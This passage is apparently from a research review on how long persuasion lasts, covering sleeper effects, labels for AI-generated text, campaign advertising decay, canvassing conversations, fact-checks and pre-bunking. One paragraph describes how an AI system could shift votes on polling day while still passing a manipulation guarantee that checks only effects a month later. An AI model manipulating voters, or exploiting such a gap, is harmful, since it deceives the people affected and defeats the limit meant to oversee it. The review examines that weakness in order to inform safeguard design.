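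Under the favourable conditions, agreement rose by an average of about 0.25 standard deviations, significantly more than the 0.08 in the no-message groups. That meets the definition of an absolute sleeper effect. On an 11-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of 2.4, a rise of this size would be 0.6 of a point. It is about as large as the ordinary fall in agreement with messages from trusted sources.

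Yet only ten of the 72 sets of data behind these conditions combined a late cue with a topic of high personal relevance. Eight of those ten used the article on the four-day week, six in Gruder's experiments and two in the replication by Pratkanis and colleagues. Kumkale and Albarracín reached the same conclusions when they left out all the experiments by Pratkanis and colleagues, but this still left Gruder's in. The studies with a late cue and motivated readers also tended to use a note disclaiming the message as the cue, so the analysis can't fully separate the effect of motivation from the effect of the note or the article.

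Two smaller experiments in the review varied people's thinking more directly. David Mazursky and Yaacov Schul asked some readers of a car advertisement to imagine driving the car and to write down their thoughts about its arguments. Agreement rose by 0.59 among these readers and fell by 0.26 among those who did not get the instructions. Joseph Priester and colleagues found a rise of 0.61 among people who enjoy effortful thinking and a fall of 0.17 among people who do not. The two experiments found the same pattern, but the estimates are very uncertain. In Priester's study, even the interval for people who enjoy effortful thinking includes zero.

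A late cue is not necessary either. Darlene Hannah and Brian Sternthal put the cue first, and agreement still rose a lot in two small groups that were asked several questions about each piece of information shortly before giving their opinions. The order may therefore matter mainly because it changes what people attend to and remember. Only 11 datasets recorded how many people remembered the cue at the follow-up. In these, agreement rose more where fewer people remembered it, which supports the idea that memory plays a role, but the studies being compared were very different.

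Riffat (2024), in *Reviving the Sleeper Effect*, tested the recommended combination in a single experiment. The 200 participants, recruited online, read a message once or twice, with a cue from a credible or non-credible source placed before or after it. The predicted rise had not appeared a week later. Contrary to expectation, people who had read the message once agreed with it more than people who had read it twice. But Riffat attributes the lack of change over time to the way the study standardised its attitude scores. If standardising set the average to zero at each survey, it would have hidden a general rise or fall, so the result is weak evidence against the effect.

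### Small samples and selective publication

The typical group that received a discounting cue had only 27 people. Kumkale and Albarracín report an average correlation of 0.42 between people's first and later answers. With that correlation, a test on 27 people would detect a true rise of 0.2 standard deviations only about one time in six. Most of the old failures to find a small sleeper effect are therefore weak evidence against it.

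Small samples also exaggerate the rises that studies do find. In a group of this size, a rise must reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant. If the true rise is 0.2, every significant rise will be at least twice the true size. If journals prefer significant results, or researchers report only the measures that produced them, the published average will be too high.

Kumkale and Albarracín looked for such a bias by plotting each result against the size of its sample. If small studies with unwelcome results were missing, the plot would have a gap on one side, but they saw none. They also checked whether the results followed a normal distribution and found no sign of bias apart from two extreme values. This is mildly reassuring, and the field had reason to publish failures because researchers disputed whether the effect existed. But 88% of the data came from journal articles, and neither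 check would reveal whether a researcher had measured several opinions and reported only the one that rose. The reviewers also had to leave out studies that did not report enough statistics. The direction of the difference between trusted and distrusted sources is therefore much more reliable than the exact size of the rise under the best conditions.

### When the source outlasts the arguments

All this work was based on the assumption that people remember arguments longer than they remember who made them. Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento (2017), in *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators*, considered the opposite case. When a trusted person makes a poor case, the weak arguments give people a reason to reject the message. If people later remember the person but not the arguments, they should become more persuaded.

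In the first experiment, 215 students judged two advertisements for an invented party in a student election, one about its policies and one about its candidates. Some saw weak proposals, such as cameras to let students check the queue at the registrar's office, from experienced students of politics and law. Others saw strong proposals, such as better pay for student jobs, from part-time students who had not chosen a subject. The students gave their opinions and immediately afterwards answered questions about either the proposals or the candidates. They gave their opinions again about 45 minutes later, on a scale from −5 to 5.

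| What students saw | Change after questions about the candidates | Change after questions about the proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Weak proposals, credible candidates | +0.40 | −0.26 |
| Strong proposals, less credible candidates | −0.53 | +0.55 |

Opinion moved towards whichever part of the campaign the questions had focused on. But the questions came between the two measurements, so they may have caused the shift without anything fading. The second experiment dealt with this problem by directing students' attention while they read. In groups of 17 to 20, support for credible candidates with weak proposals rose by 0.50 when students had concentrated on the candidates. Support for strong proposals from less credible candidates rose by 0.72 when students had concentrated on the proposals. Opinions hardly moved when the candidates and proposals were both good or both bad, as expected if it made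 no difference which part people remembered.

Students also recalled more of the part they had concentrated on, and this difference in recall statistically accounted for much of the change in opinion. But the recall test came after the final opinion question, so students may have recalled whatever suited the opinion they had just given. Albarracín and colleagues found that the data fitted this explanation too.

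The third experiment lasted a week and had a no-message group. Students in Turkey read weak arguments for joining the European Union, attributed to a professor who worked on the question. Those who had first rated the professor's expertise and trustworthiness became more favourable by 0.44 points over the week. Those who read the arguments without rating him did not change, and neither did the no-message group. The gap between the group that rated the professor and the no-message group grew from about 0.75 points to 1.28. The initial gap was not statistically significant, and the researchers assigned whole sessions rather than individuals to conditions, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

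These rises are small and nobody tracked them beyond a week, but they undermine the assumption that people always forget the source before the message. A charismatic candidate or a well-known expert may be easier to remember than anything they said, and in that case discrediting the arguments would offer only temporary protection. When Albarracín and colleagues re-examined the older studies, they found that agreement had risen by 0.13 standard deviations when the description of a distrusted source was brief and had not changed when it was long.

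### Warnings and labels as discounting cues

A label that marks an article as false or AI-generated is a discounting cue if it makes readers trust the article less. The editor's note in Gruder's experiments closely resembles a fact-checker's label, since it told readers that new research had contradicted the article. The note reduced the article's influence at first, but in the replication few readers could recall it six weeks later, and the article had regained some influence.

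The studies that Kumkale and Albarracín reviewed suggest that a disclaimer leads to a larger delayed rise in agreement than the name of a distrusted source does. The rise was 0.22 standard deviations with a disclaimer and 0.02 with a distrusted source. Part of the difference comes from order, because the disclaimers always followed the message. But even when the name of a distrusted source came last, the rise was only 0.09, with a confidence interval that included zero. Labelling a text as written by an AI system is more like naming its source than adding a disclaimer, because the label does not mark the text as wrong. If the older results carry over, such a label should produce a small delayed rise at most, and none if it doesn't lower persuasion initially.

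Putting the label before the text might not solve the problem. Readers who saw the editor's note first showed no delayed growth in persuasion, but the article had persuaded them moderately from the start. The better placement depends on readers' eventual opinions. If opinions were measured only on the first day, the late label would look better even if both groups agreed equally with the article six weeks later. A brief reminder of the label at the moment of decision may work better than either placement, since Kelman and Hovland found that reminding people of the source restored its influence.

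A convincing experiment on labels would compare labelled text, unlabelled text and no text, immediately and weeks later, and would need many more people than the classic studies had. Suppose the true rise is 0.25 standard deviations with a label and 0.08 with no text, as in Kumkale and Albarracín's best case. Given the correlation they report between first and later answers, an experimenter would need about 630 people in each of those two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

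## Political advertising and effects that last days, 2000 to 2013

Two studies of American elections measured how long campaign advertisements persuade people, and both found that most of the effect was gone within days. Unlike the students in the sleeper-effect experiments, who read an article because a researcher had asked them to, people who see campaign advertisements have not asked for them and may be only half watching.

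### Randomised advertising in Texas

In January 2006 Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, was preparing for a March primary, the vote in which a party picks its candidate. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) used about $2 million of his television and radio advertising in what they describe, in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, as the first large-scale experiment with paid political advertising. According to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, the campaign lasted three weeks and covered 20 media markets (areas served by the same local television stations). In 18 of them, the researchers chose at random when the television advertisements would start and how many would run. They also randomised the timing of the radio advertisements. The main television advertisement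 showed landscapes, schools and doctors' offices while Perry said he was proud to call himself a Texan.

Interviewers telephoned about 1,000 registered voters a day and asked whom they would vote for, without mentioning the advertising. Because the advertisements started at different times in different markets, the researchers could compare markets where they were running with markets where they had not started or had run the week before. The interviewers called voters again about a month after the television campaign, shortly before the primary.

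Advertisers measure volume in *gross rating points*, or GRPs, the number of times an advertisement is seen per 100 targeted households. A hundred points is an average of one viewing per household, though some households will see the advertisement many times and others never. The heaviest schedule that Gerber and colleagues assigned was 1,000 points a week, or about ten viewings per household.

Each 1,000 points raised Perry's share of the vote by 4.73 percentage points in the week of broadcast. A week later, the effect of the same advertisements was −0.17 percentage points, according to a passage from the study quoted in Washington Monthly (2012). Radio advertising had no significant effect. J-PAL reports that the television effect had disappeared by the primary.

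These estimates are less precise than you would expect from the number of interviews, largely because the researchers randomised only 18 markets rather than individual voters. An effect of 4.73 points that halved every day would fall to 0.04 points after a week, and one that halved every three days would fall to 0.9 points. With 18 markets, either would be hard to distinguish from zero. The Texas result is good evidence that most of the effect disappeared within about a week, but it is not precise enough to estimate a half-life.

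### The rate of decay in 2000 and 2006

To estimate how quickly the effects of advertising fade, Hill and colleagues matched 12,467 telephone interviews from the 2000 presidential election, conducted between 1 September and election day, to records of television advertising in the 75 largest media markets. For each respondent, they counted both sides' advertising in the local market on the day of the interview and on each of the 42 days before it. They did the same for 2006 with an internet survey of 3,002 people in nine Midwestern markets, most of whom were choosing a governor, a senator and a member of the House of Representatives.

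This study was not randomised. Campaigns advertise most where they expect a close race, and they also send volunteers and make phone calls there, so a link between advertising and support could have other causes. Hill and colleagues therefore compared each market with itself at other times and adjusted for each week's national news. They also adjusted separately for each market in the last 14 days of the presidential race, when campaigns do most of their canvassing. Anything else that rose and fell day by day with the advertising in the same market could still bias their estimates.

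They also checked people who reported watching no television news, and found no detectable effect of advertising on them. This check is weak, because only 864 people were in that group and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as everyone else's. The agreement with the Texas experiment is more reassuring, because that experiment was randomised and also found rapid fading. For the amount of advertising in the Texas experiment, the model from the 2006 races predicts an effect of 8.07 points, with a standard error of 2.41, which is compatible with the roughly 5 points found in Texas.

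To describe the fading, Hill and colleagues borrowed curves from research on how people forget words and simple facts, since nobody had made a similar comparison for persuasion. They compared the exponential and the power law with two others. One was a logarithmic curve, in which equal ratios of time bring equal losses. The other was a form of the Weibull curve:

E(t) = E(0) × e^(−d√t)

The effect decays exponentially in the square root of time. It loses the same fraction between days 0 and 1 as between days 1 and 4 or days 4 and 9, so it falls quickly at first and then more slowly.

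The Weibull curve fitted the presidential data best, with the power law just behind, but the evidence for either curve is much weaker than the evidence that advertising fades. With each model at its best fit, the survey answers are about 40 times as probable under the Weibull curve as under a model with no decay, but less than 4 times as probable as under the exponential. Hill and colleagues chose between the curves partly by grouping advertisements by age, an analysis that assumed no formula for the decay. A viewing on the day of the interview had 38 times the effect of one from the previous six weeks. Yet advertisements from the previous ten days had only modestly more effect than those from 11 to 42 days before, which suggests a steep drop followed by a slow decline.

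They put the half-life in the presidential race at about four days, but the coefficient they report for the Weibull curve implies about two, as does the power law. Moving the Weibull coefficient by one standard error in either direction gives a half-life anywhere from one to seven days, so the data support no estimate more precise than "a few days".

The effect remaining at six weeks is even less certain. The Weibull curve leaves 4% of the initial effect on day 42, less than half of what the power law leaves. Neither curve can reach zero, so any remainder is partly a product of the formulas. But according to the abstract of an earlier draft of the study, which National Review printed in *Campaign Ads' Effect 'Almost All Gone By The End of the Second Week'*, the ads lost 50 to 75% of their effect in the first week and almost all of it by the end of the second.

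In the races for governor, Senate and House, the effect of advertising had a half-life of only one to two days, and Hill and colleagues found little sign of any effect after about five days. They caution that few of these races had much early advertising, so a small lasting effect would have been hard to detect.

The table shows what their models predict if, every day for six weeks, one candidate's advertisements get two viewings per household and the opponent's get one. The figures, with 95% confidence intervals, are gains in percentage points for a voter who would otherwise be equally likely to choose either candidate.

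| Election | Gain from the last week's advertisements | Gain from the five weeks before |
|---|---|---|
| President, 2000 | 1.9 (1.2 to 3.5) | 2.1 (0.0 to 3.2) |
| Governor, Senate and House, 2006 | 4.9 (2.5 to 8.1) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.9) |

In the presidential race, five weeks of older advertising added about as much as the final week alone, although the interval for the older advertising only just excludes zero. In the other races, the advertisements had a larger effect at first, but the older ones added nothing.

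### Opinions built from memory and opinions kept in store

To explain why the advertisements with the larger initial effect faded faster, Hill and colleagues use a distinction that the psychologists Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park drew in 1986. A *memory-based judgement* is an opinion that someone forms when asked, from whatever comes to mind. An *online judgement* is an opinion that someone revises as each message arrives and then stores; "online" here does not refer to the internet.

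Suppose two residents read the same leaflet in favour of the tram. One is already deciding how to vote, and she concludes that the tram is a slightly better idea than she had thought. A month later she has forgotten the leaflet but remembers her conclusion, so she is still more favourable. Her neighbour does not expect to be asked his opinion and draws no conclusion from the leaflet. If a pollster rings that evening, he remembers the claim about shorter journeys and says he supports the tram. A month later he no longer thinks of the claim and answers as he would have without the leaflet.

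A population with both kinds of people produces a steep drop and then a long tail. If a message raises support by 10 points, of which 9 come from memory-based judgements with a half-life of three days and 1 comes from stored opinions that do not fade, the total effect is:

E(t) = 9 × 0.5^(t/3) + 1

The effect falls to 5.5 points after three days, 2.1 after nine and 1.1 after three weeks. But the curve cannot show that there are two kinds of people, because it would have the same shape if everybody forgot quickly at first and more slowly later.

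Hill and colleagues review the experimental evidence for the two processes. Milton Lodge, Marco Steenbergen and Shawn Brau had people read the policy positions of fictitious candidates. After a delay, participants listed the positions they could remember and rated the candidates. Their ratings reflected all the positions they had read, including those they had forgotten, as online judgement predicts.

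Those participants read everything in one sitting. In a 2012 study, Mitchell spread a similar procedure over several weeks. Each week, participants learned one new position and rated the candidate again. This time the latest position dominated the ratings. Participants kept a running impression of the candidate but did not use it when giving their weekly opinion. A stored judgement therefore preserves a message's influence only if people use it when they decide.

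Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested durability more directly in 2011, with arguments about urban growth. Strong arguments changed the opinions of people in an internet sample, but most of the change was gone 21 days later. Opinions stayed changed only in a small group who scored highest on a test of *need for cognition*, a person's inclination to think hard. The researchers could not assign this trait at random, so something else about these people might explain the difference.

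Petty and Cacioppo's *elaboration likelihood model*, which helped to explain when sleeper effects appear, makes a similar prediction. Elaboration means thinking about the arguments in a message. People who do this take the central route to an opinion, while people who rely on a quick signal take the peripheral route.

The two theories overlap, but Hastie and Park's concerns when someone forms an opinion, while Petty and Cacioppo's concerns how much thought goes into it. Someone could decide on the spot that a candidate looks honest and store that impression without weighing any arguments. Hill and colleagues treat the theories as closely related because both link effort to storage in long-term memory. They also note that the main review of whether carefully formed attitudes last longer covered only a few studies, some with validity problems.

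On their account, voters care less about a House race than about the presidency, so they are more likely to respond based on whatever they saw that evening, which produces a large effect that soon disappears. Differences by education in the 2000 data also fit this account. Among the least educated voters, the initial effect was large and faded fast. It was smaller but lasted longer among voters with a middling level of education, and the most educated hardly moved. People who follow politics closely have also usually chosen a candidate before the last two months, so the people left to persuade are mostly less attentive.

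This explanation is plausible, but Hill and colleagues did not observe how any voter formed an opinion, and they call for more field research to confirm it. Gerber and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion in Texas. They thought the rapid fading fitted *priming* better than online judgement. In priming, a message briefly brings certain considerations to mind.

How long an advertisement's effect lasts may also depend on its content. Across Coppock's 18 experiments, the effects of giving people information lasted longer than the effects of *framing*, which emphasises one aspect of an issue without adding facts. Perry's television advertisement contained little information and appealed heavily to state pride. His radio advertisements listed more achievements, but they had no measurable initial effect, so they cannot be used to test whether the effect of facts would have lasted longer.

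### How a short-lived effect changes an election

Voters choose on a particular day, so an effect that lasts two days can still decide the result if people act on such temporary opinions and do not merely report them to pollsters. Hill and colleagues tested whether they do, using the 2000 presidential results from 3,027 counties. Each viewing of an advertisement on the day before the election had about 28 times as much influence on the vote as a viewing in earlier weeks. An advantage of two viewings to one on that last day was worth 0.34 percentage points (standard error 0.09). The surveys had implied 0.22.

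The county analysis is less reliable than the survey analysis because each county voted only once. The researchers could not compare a market with itself at another time, so they compared it with other markets in the same state, which may have differed in ways that also affected the vote. Still, voting returns and survey answers are separate sources of data, and both show that recent advertising mattered most.

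The predicted effects are large enough to matter in a close race. In the last week of the 2000 campaign, George W. Bush's advertisements in the most contested states averaged 25 viewings per household a day and Al Gore's averaged 20. Hill and colleagues estimate that this gave Bush an extra 0.64 points in those states. In Ohio in 2006, the Republican congresswoman Deborah Pryce won by less than one point. They estimate that her late advertising advantage was worth 2.23 points, with a standard error of 1.13.

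Early spending looks much less useful in races below the presidential level. Meg Whitman spent $140 million on her 2010 campaign for governor of California, compared with Jerry Brown's $25 million, and much of it went on summer advertising. She led until mid-September, fell behind once Brown began to spend, and lost clearly. Her campaign is weak evidence, since she might have lost for other reasons, but it illustrates the conclusion that advertising in these races wins support only temporarily. J-PAL calculates that a week of the heaviest television advertising in Texas cost about $3 million, or less than $5 for each voter shifted if it moved 5% of an electorate of 14 million. A candidate who stopped advertising two weeks before the vote would have spent the same amount per voter and gained almost no votes on election day.

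A steady flow of messages can sustain an effect that would otherwise fade, because each new message replaces some of what the earlier ones have lost. Daron Shaw, one of the Texas researchers, found in 1999 that presidential debates shifted support for at least ten days, but he thought continuing news coverage of who had won might explain this. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan found that the television channel Fox News raised support for Republicans, although their study could not show how long the effect would last if the channel went off air. Hill and colleagues suggest that short-term effects may also become long-term ones with wartime propaganda and the constant argument between political parties.

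A manipulation guarantee that limits only the effect a month after a message would miss influence that lasts only days. An AI system could change how someone votes on polling day and still meet the limit if the effect faded within the month. The limit would also provide little assurance for people who use the system every day, because they may never go a month without a new message.

### Forgetting and cancellation

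An effect can disappear from surveys even if nobody has forgotten the message. Suppose a poster raises support for the tram by 5 points on Monday, and a leaflet from the tram's opponents lowers it by 5 points on Thursday. A survey on Friday would show average support back where it started, but both messages may still be having their full effect. If so, support would still be 5 points higher without the leaflet. An effect that usually disappears through cancellation would therefore last much longer for a persuader who faces no organised opposition.

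Hill and colleagues' design deals with part of this problem. They recorded both candidates' television advertising and used the difference between the two for each day. If the effect faded only because the opponent's advertisements cancelled it, an advertisement seen three weeks before the interview would have counted as much as one seen that day, but it counted for far less. However, they had no such record of news stories, phone calls or arguments between friends. These could make the effect appear to decay if they tended to follow one side's advertising and counter it, as when a newspaper disputes a claim a few days after it airs.

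Because Perry's advertisements were assigned to Texas markets at random, messages from his rivals that would have appeared anyway should have reached markets with and without the advertisements about equally. Those messages could lower his support everywhere but should not close the gap in support between markets. If the advertisements provoked replies from rivals or local journalists only where Perry was on air, the gap would close, and this would look like fading. But to explain the result, the replies would have had to reach those markets within a week and be about as strong as the advertisements.

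An experimenter could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning people to receive the message, a reply to it, both or neither, and then surveying all four groups several times. If the effect fades as fast in the group that received only the message as in the group that received both, the reply is not the cause. Participants would still meet other opinions in daily life, so it would help to choose a subject that few people are arguing about. Chong and Druckman's experiment comes closer to meeting that condition than a study of a live election does, because a general argument about urban growth is less likely to meet an organised reply within three weeks. Most of the change they produced still faded. Ordinary forgetting therefore probably explains much of the fading in the election studies, although cancellation may have speeded it up.

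### Estimates from later elections

Hill and colleagues repeated their analysis with data from the 2012 presidential election, which John Sides and Lynn Vavreck had collected for their book *The Gamble*. The half-life was about three days, and the initial effect was larger than in 2000. The sample was only 60% as large, so the difference from the four-day half-life in 2000 means little.

Later research has focused on the size of the effect. A summary by Climate Advocacy Lab describes 59 experiments, with 34,000 people, that tested real advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign. The advertisements slightly changed how favourably people viewed the candidates but had no significant effect on vote choice. When the immediate effect is that small, it is very hard to measure how it decays.

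Bird and Peress (2025), in the online appendix to *Estimating the Persuasive Effects of Advertising in Presidential Primary Elections*, estimate that 1,000 gross rating points of positive advertising would have added about 1.5 percentage points to the vote of either Gore or his rival Bill Bradley in the 2000 Democratic primary. The same amount of advertising attacking either man would have had an effect of about 2.5 points. Both effects are well below the 4.73 points found in Texas. Timing may explain part of the gap, because an estimate that mixes recent and older advertising will be lower than one for the week of broadcast. The 2025 estimates do not include a half-life, so the evidence on how fast the effects of television advertising fade still comes mainly from the elections of 2000, 2006 and 2012.

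Other influences on political opinion have lasted longer than these advertisements. In Coppock's survey experiments, where participants had agreed to read or watch something, about half the original effect remained after ten days. Reports of American casualties in Iraq reduced support for the war, and Hill and colleagues estimated by eye from another team's graph that this effect had a half-life of about 30 days. Some conversations have changed opinions for months.

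## Conversations, corrections and reminders, 2016 to 2026

Television campaign advertisements lose most of their effect within days, but some ten-minute conversations with strangers have changed attitudes for months. Newspaper opinion pieces and fact-checks fall between the two. Comparing them gives some idea of what makes persuasion last, although researchers have rarely measured them the same way.

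### Conversations on the doorstep

In December 2014, Miami-Dade County in Florida passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination. Two campaign groups feared a backlash and sent volunteers and staff to talk to voters at home. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, tested these visits in an experiment. They recruited 1,825 registered voters by post for what looked like an unrelated opinion survey. They then randomly assigned each household to a conversation with canvassers about either transgender people or recycling. The canvassers reached 501 of these voters.

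The conversation about transgender people took about ten minutes. The canvasser asked for the voter's view of the law, showed a video with arguments on both sides, and asked about a time when other people had judged the voter for being different. The canvasser then encouraged the voter to see how this resembled the experiences of transgender people, and asked whether the conversation had changed the voter's mind.

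The researchers surveyed the voters after 3 days, 3 weeks, 6 weeks and 3 months. Each time, those who had talked about transgender people were more accepting of them than those who had talked about recycling. They rated transgender people about 10 points higher on a *feeling thermometer*, a survey scale for how warmly people feel towards a group. By comparison, Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012.

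Support for the law itself did not differ between the groups in the first two surveys. The researchers suspected that many voters did not know the word "transgender", so they defined it from the third survey onwards. Support was then 0.36 points higher, on a seven-point scale, among voters who had talked about transgender people. In the same survey, everyone watched an advertisement attacking such laws. Support fell in both groups, but a difference of 0.40 points remained. By the three-month survey, support had recovered from the advertisement and the difference was 0.30 points.

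The same people therefore seem to have remained persuaded by a conversation after the effect of an advertisement wore off. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the differences of 0.40 and 0.30 are statistically significant only on a one-sided test, and everyone saw an advertisement, so there was no comparison group to show what support would have been without it.

The finding needed replicating, partly because *Science* had recently retracted a study of similar conversations about same-sex marriage. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three further experiments, in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 voters. The first was about unauthorised immigrants in the United States and took place in Tennessee and California before the 2018 midterm elections. The other two were about transgender people, one at the door and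 one by telephone.

In the immigration experiment, some voters heard arguments and exchanged personal stories with the canvasser, for example about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion. Others heard the same arguments without the stories. A comparison group chatted briefly about another subject. The table shows the effects of the conversations with stories, in standard deviations.

| Conversation | Outcome | 1 week | 1 month | 3 to 6 months |
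|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants, at the door | Support for inclusive policies | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Immigrants, at the door | Lower prejudice | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Transgender people, at the door, personal stories and a video | Support for inclusive policies | 0.09 | 0.07 | No survey |
| Transgender people, at the door, personal stories and a video | Lower prejudice | 0.09 | 0.09 | No survey |
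| Transgender people, at the door, video story only | Support for inclusive policies | 0.07 | 0.05 | No survey |
| Transgender people, at the door, video story only | Lower prejudice | 0.10 | 0.07 | No survey |
| Transgender people, by telephone | Support for inclusive policies | 0.03 | 0.03 | No survey |
| Transgender people, by telephone | Lower prejudice | 0.05 | 0.06 | No survey |

These effects are small. On a scale from 0 to 100 where answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.08 standard deviations would be 2 points. The effects are averages over everyone who came to the door or the phone, including people who then declined to talk. Among people who went on to give their opinion on immigration policy, the effect averaged 0.12.

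The effects also faded slowly, if at all. The final survey on immigration came about four and a half months after the conversation on average, and by then the effect on policy views was 73% of its size in the first week. But each estimate has a standard error of about 0.03, so the data are as consistent with no fading as with the loss of half the effect.

A larger problem is that the first surveys began three days to a week after the conversations, so the share of the initial effect that remained is unknown. The results would look the same if the initial effect had been twice as large as the one first measured and half of it had faded before that survey.

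The conversations without stories had no detectable effect in any survey, and Kalla and Broockman conclude that the exchange of stories was primarily responsible for the lasting change. That is a fair reading of the later surveys, but arguments alone may have persuaded voters for a day or two, an effect that the missing measurement could have detected. The conversations with stories were also longer, at 11 minutes compared with 5. Length is probably not the explanation, since in the second experiment an 8-minute version worked about as well as a version of 10 or 11 minutes. Kalla and Broockman's later paper, *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice* (2023), compared different uses of stories and found support for *perspective-getting*, which means hearing about the experiences of someone from the group in question.

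It is unclear how long the effects last beyond these surveys. In Inverse's *Talking to Bigots Temporarily Cures Bigotry*, Broockman said of the 2016 study, "We don't have data beyond three months."

### Conversations across party lines

Other conversations of about the same length had effects that disappeared. Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired Democrats with Republicans they did not know for video calls, typically 12 minutes long, about their idea of a perfect day. The website told only some pairs, chosen at random, that they would be talking to a supporter of the other party.

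Immediately afterwards, people who knew their partner's party felt 9 degrees (0.34 standard deviations) warmer towards the other party's voters than people who did not. Three months later, the difference was −0.02 standard deviations. People who knew had also become more likely to think the other side respected them, but that effect did not last either.

Santoro and Broockman had expected the effect to fade because a chat about a perfect day gives people little new information to think through, and afterwards they return to the friends, family and media that made them dislike the other party. The doorstep conversations included steps meant to make the effect last. Voters were asked to explain their views and, at the end, to say whether they had changed their minds. This could lead them to form a new opinion and remember it, instead of working one out from memory at each survey. That explanation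 is plausible but untested, because the doorstep experiments never compared conversations with and without the final question.

The two sets of results may also conflict less than they appear to. Only 478 people in this experiment had a video call, too few for the follow-up to detect an effect as small as the immigration conversations' average of 0.08 standard deviations. Most of the video calls' large initial effect may have faded and a small part lasted, while the doorstep surveys may have started only after a similar early loss. To find out, researchers would need to survey people immediately after a doorstep conversation and follow up many more people after a video call.

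CIVICA's *Bridging the divide* describes an experiment in which one conversation across party lines reduced hostility between supporters of different parties for at least three months. In Santoro and Broockman's second experiment, talking about a perfect day again increased warmth towards the other party, but discussing why each person supported their own party had no detectable effect. That experiment had no follow-up to measure how long the increase lasted.

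### Opinion pieces and issue advertisements

A fixed text can also persuade people for weeks, as Coppock and colleagues found when they tested newspaper opinion pieces. They recruited 3,571 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read either one of five published articles arguing for a libertarian position or nothing. The articles took two to four minutes to read. Their immediate effects on a seven-point scale ranged from 0.43 points, for an article questioning alarm about climate change, to 0.92, for one defending Wall Street.

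About half of the effect remained at both day 10 and day 30, though the researchers had expected it to fall further between the two. The articles barely changed opinions on subjects they did not discuss, so participants were not simply giving more libertarian answers to please the researchers.

A second experiment tested four of the articles on 2,181 journalists, congressional staff, academics and other professionals. The immediate effects averaged 0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.52 on Mechanical Turk, according to *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*. The errata list ten corrections, which don't change the study's conclusions.

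Television advertisements on policy issues did much worse. In *"Outside Lobbying" over the Airwaves*, Kalla and Broockman (2021) randomly assigned 31,404 voters to see three weeks of advertisements about either immigration or discrimination against transgender people. They surveyed some voters while the advertisements were running, others one day after they stopped and others three days after. Three of the four advertisements had little influence on opinion even while they were running. The fourth had an effect that faded within a day.

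These advertisements dealt with the same two issues as the doorstep conversations, so the subject alone can't explain why the effects of the conversations lasted longer. Viewers could still recall seeing the advertisements, and they remembered a fact from one of them. People can therefore remember what a message told them without being more persuaded by it, as in the experiment on the Affordable Care Act.

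The follow-up methods may partly explain why the results for the articles and the advertisements differed. Readers of the articles knew that the same study was contacting them again, which could have reminded them of the article. The voters in the television experiment answered surveys that seemed unrelated to the advertisements. But the doorstep experiments also used surveys that seemed unrelated to the visits, and they still found lasting effects.

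### Fact-checks

Fact-checks target belief in one particular claim, and their effect usually fades within weeks. In *The ephemeral effects of fact-checks on COVID-19 misperceptions in the United States, Great Britain and Canada*, Carey, Guess and colleagues (2022) found that fact-checks reduced false beliefs about the pandemic, especially among the people most likely to hold them. The reductions did not last in later surveys, even when people had seen fact-checks repeatedly.

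*Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections*, a list of corrections on Coppock's website, withdraws a claim of longer-lasting effects. The claim came from a study of the 2020 US election that tested fact-checks on 17,629 people in eight experiments. The published article reported that half of the effect was still detectable after more than two weeks.

| Time after the fact-check | Share remaining, as published | Share remaining, corrected |
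|---|---|---|
| One week | 66.4% | 48.9% |
| More than two weeks | 50% | 34.3%, not distinguishable from zero |

The published result came from two mistakes. The article's main text repeated figures from an earlier version of the analysis, and some of the code meant to analyse the third survey used answers from the second. That faulty code produced the only statistical support for an effect after two weeks. The one-week result still stands, although the share of the effect that remained is smaller than the article reported.

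The 95% confidence interval for the corrected two-week figure runs from −7% to 76%, so the study can't show whether the effect had gone or mostly remained. The researchers had followed only six claims for two weeks. The effect was still detectable for one of them, a claim about Donald Trump's response to the separation of children from their families, and it had hardly faded. The *Errata* conclude that this correction survived intact and the others did not. The conclusion about the others is too strong, because a few imprecise estimates can miss an effect that is still there.

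Better evidence comes from two experiments with 6,983 people, reported in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (Chae, Groeling and Song, 2026). Fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but the effects largely faded within two weeks. The researchers found no lasting *belief echoes*, which are effects that a false claim still has on people's attitudes after they accept that it is false.

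In the corrected analysis of the 2020 study, the fact-checks had about thirteen times as much immediate effect on beliefs about the claims as on feelings towards the people and institutions involved.

### Warnings before a false claim

Researchers can warn people about a false claim in advance instead of correcting it afterwards, which they call *pre-bunking* or inoculation. Before the 2024 US election, Mitchell Linegar, Betsy Sinclair and two colleagues tested warnings written by an AI system. According to Washington University in St. Louis, 4,293 registered voters took part. Some read a warning about one of five election rumours, such as voter fraud or the hacking of voting machines, while others read a neutral article about remote work. Both groups then read an article promoting the rumour.

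Belief in the rumour rose by 0.43 points on a ten-point scale among people who had not read the warning, and fell slightly among those who had. The warning initially reduced belief by 0.55 points. A week later the reduction was 0.17 points, or 31% of the original. The warning also raised confidence in the national vote count by about 0.19 points, but this effect did not last the week.

The warning's effect may have shrunk because the rumour article's influence faded, even if every warned reader remembered the warning. Most of the initial difference between the groups arose because the article made unwarned readers more likely to believe the rumour. Judging by the immediate figures, belief fell by about 0.12 points among warned readers. If they had stayed at that level while unwarned readers returned to where they started, the difference after a week would have been 0.12 points, close to the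 measured 0.17. A third group that read neither the warning nor the rumour would show which effect had faded.

WashU also reports that belief in the rumours was about 1 point lower among Republicans and moderates after a week. This is hard to reconcile with an average effect of 0.17. If these people made up half the sample, a 1-point effect on them would by itself produce an average effect of 0.5. The 1-point figure may describe a change since the first survey rather than a difference from the comparison group.

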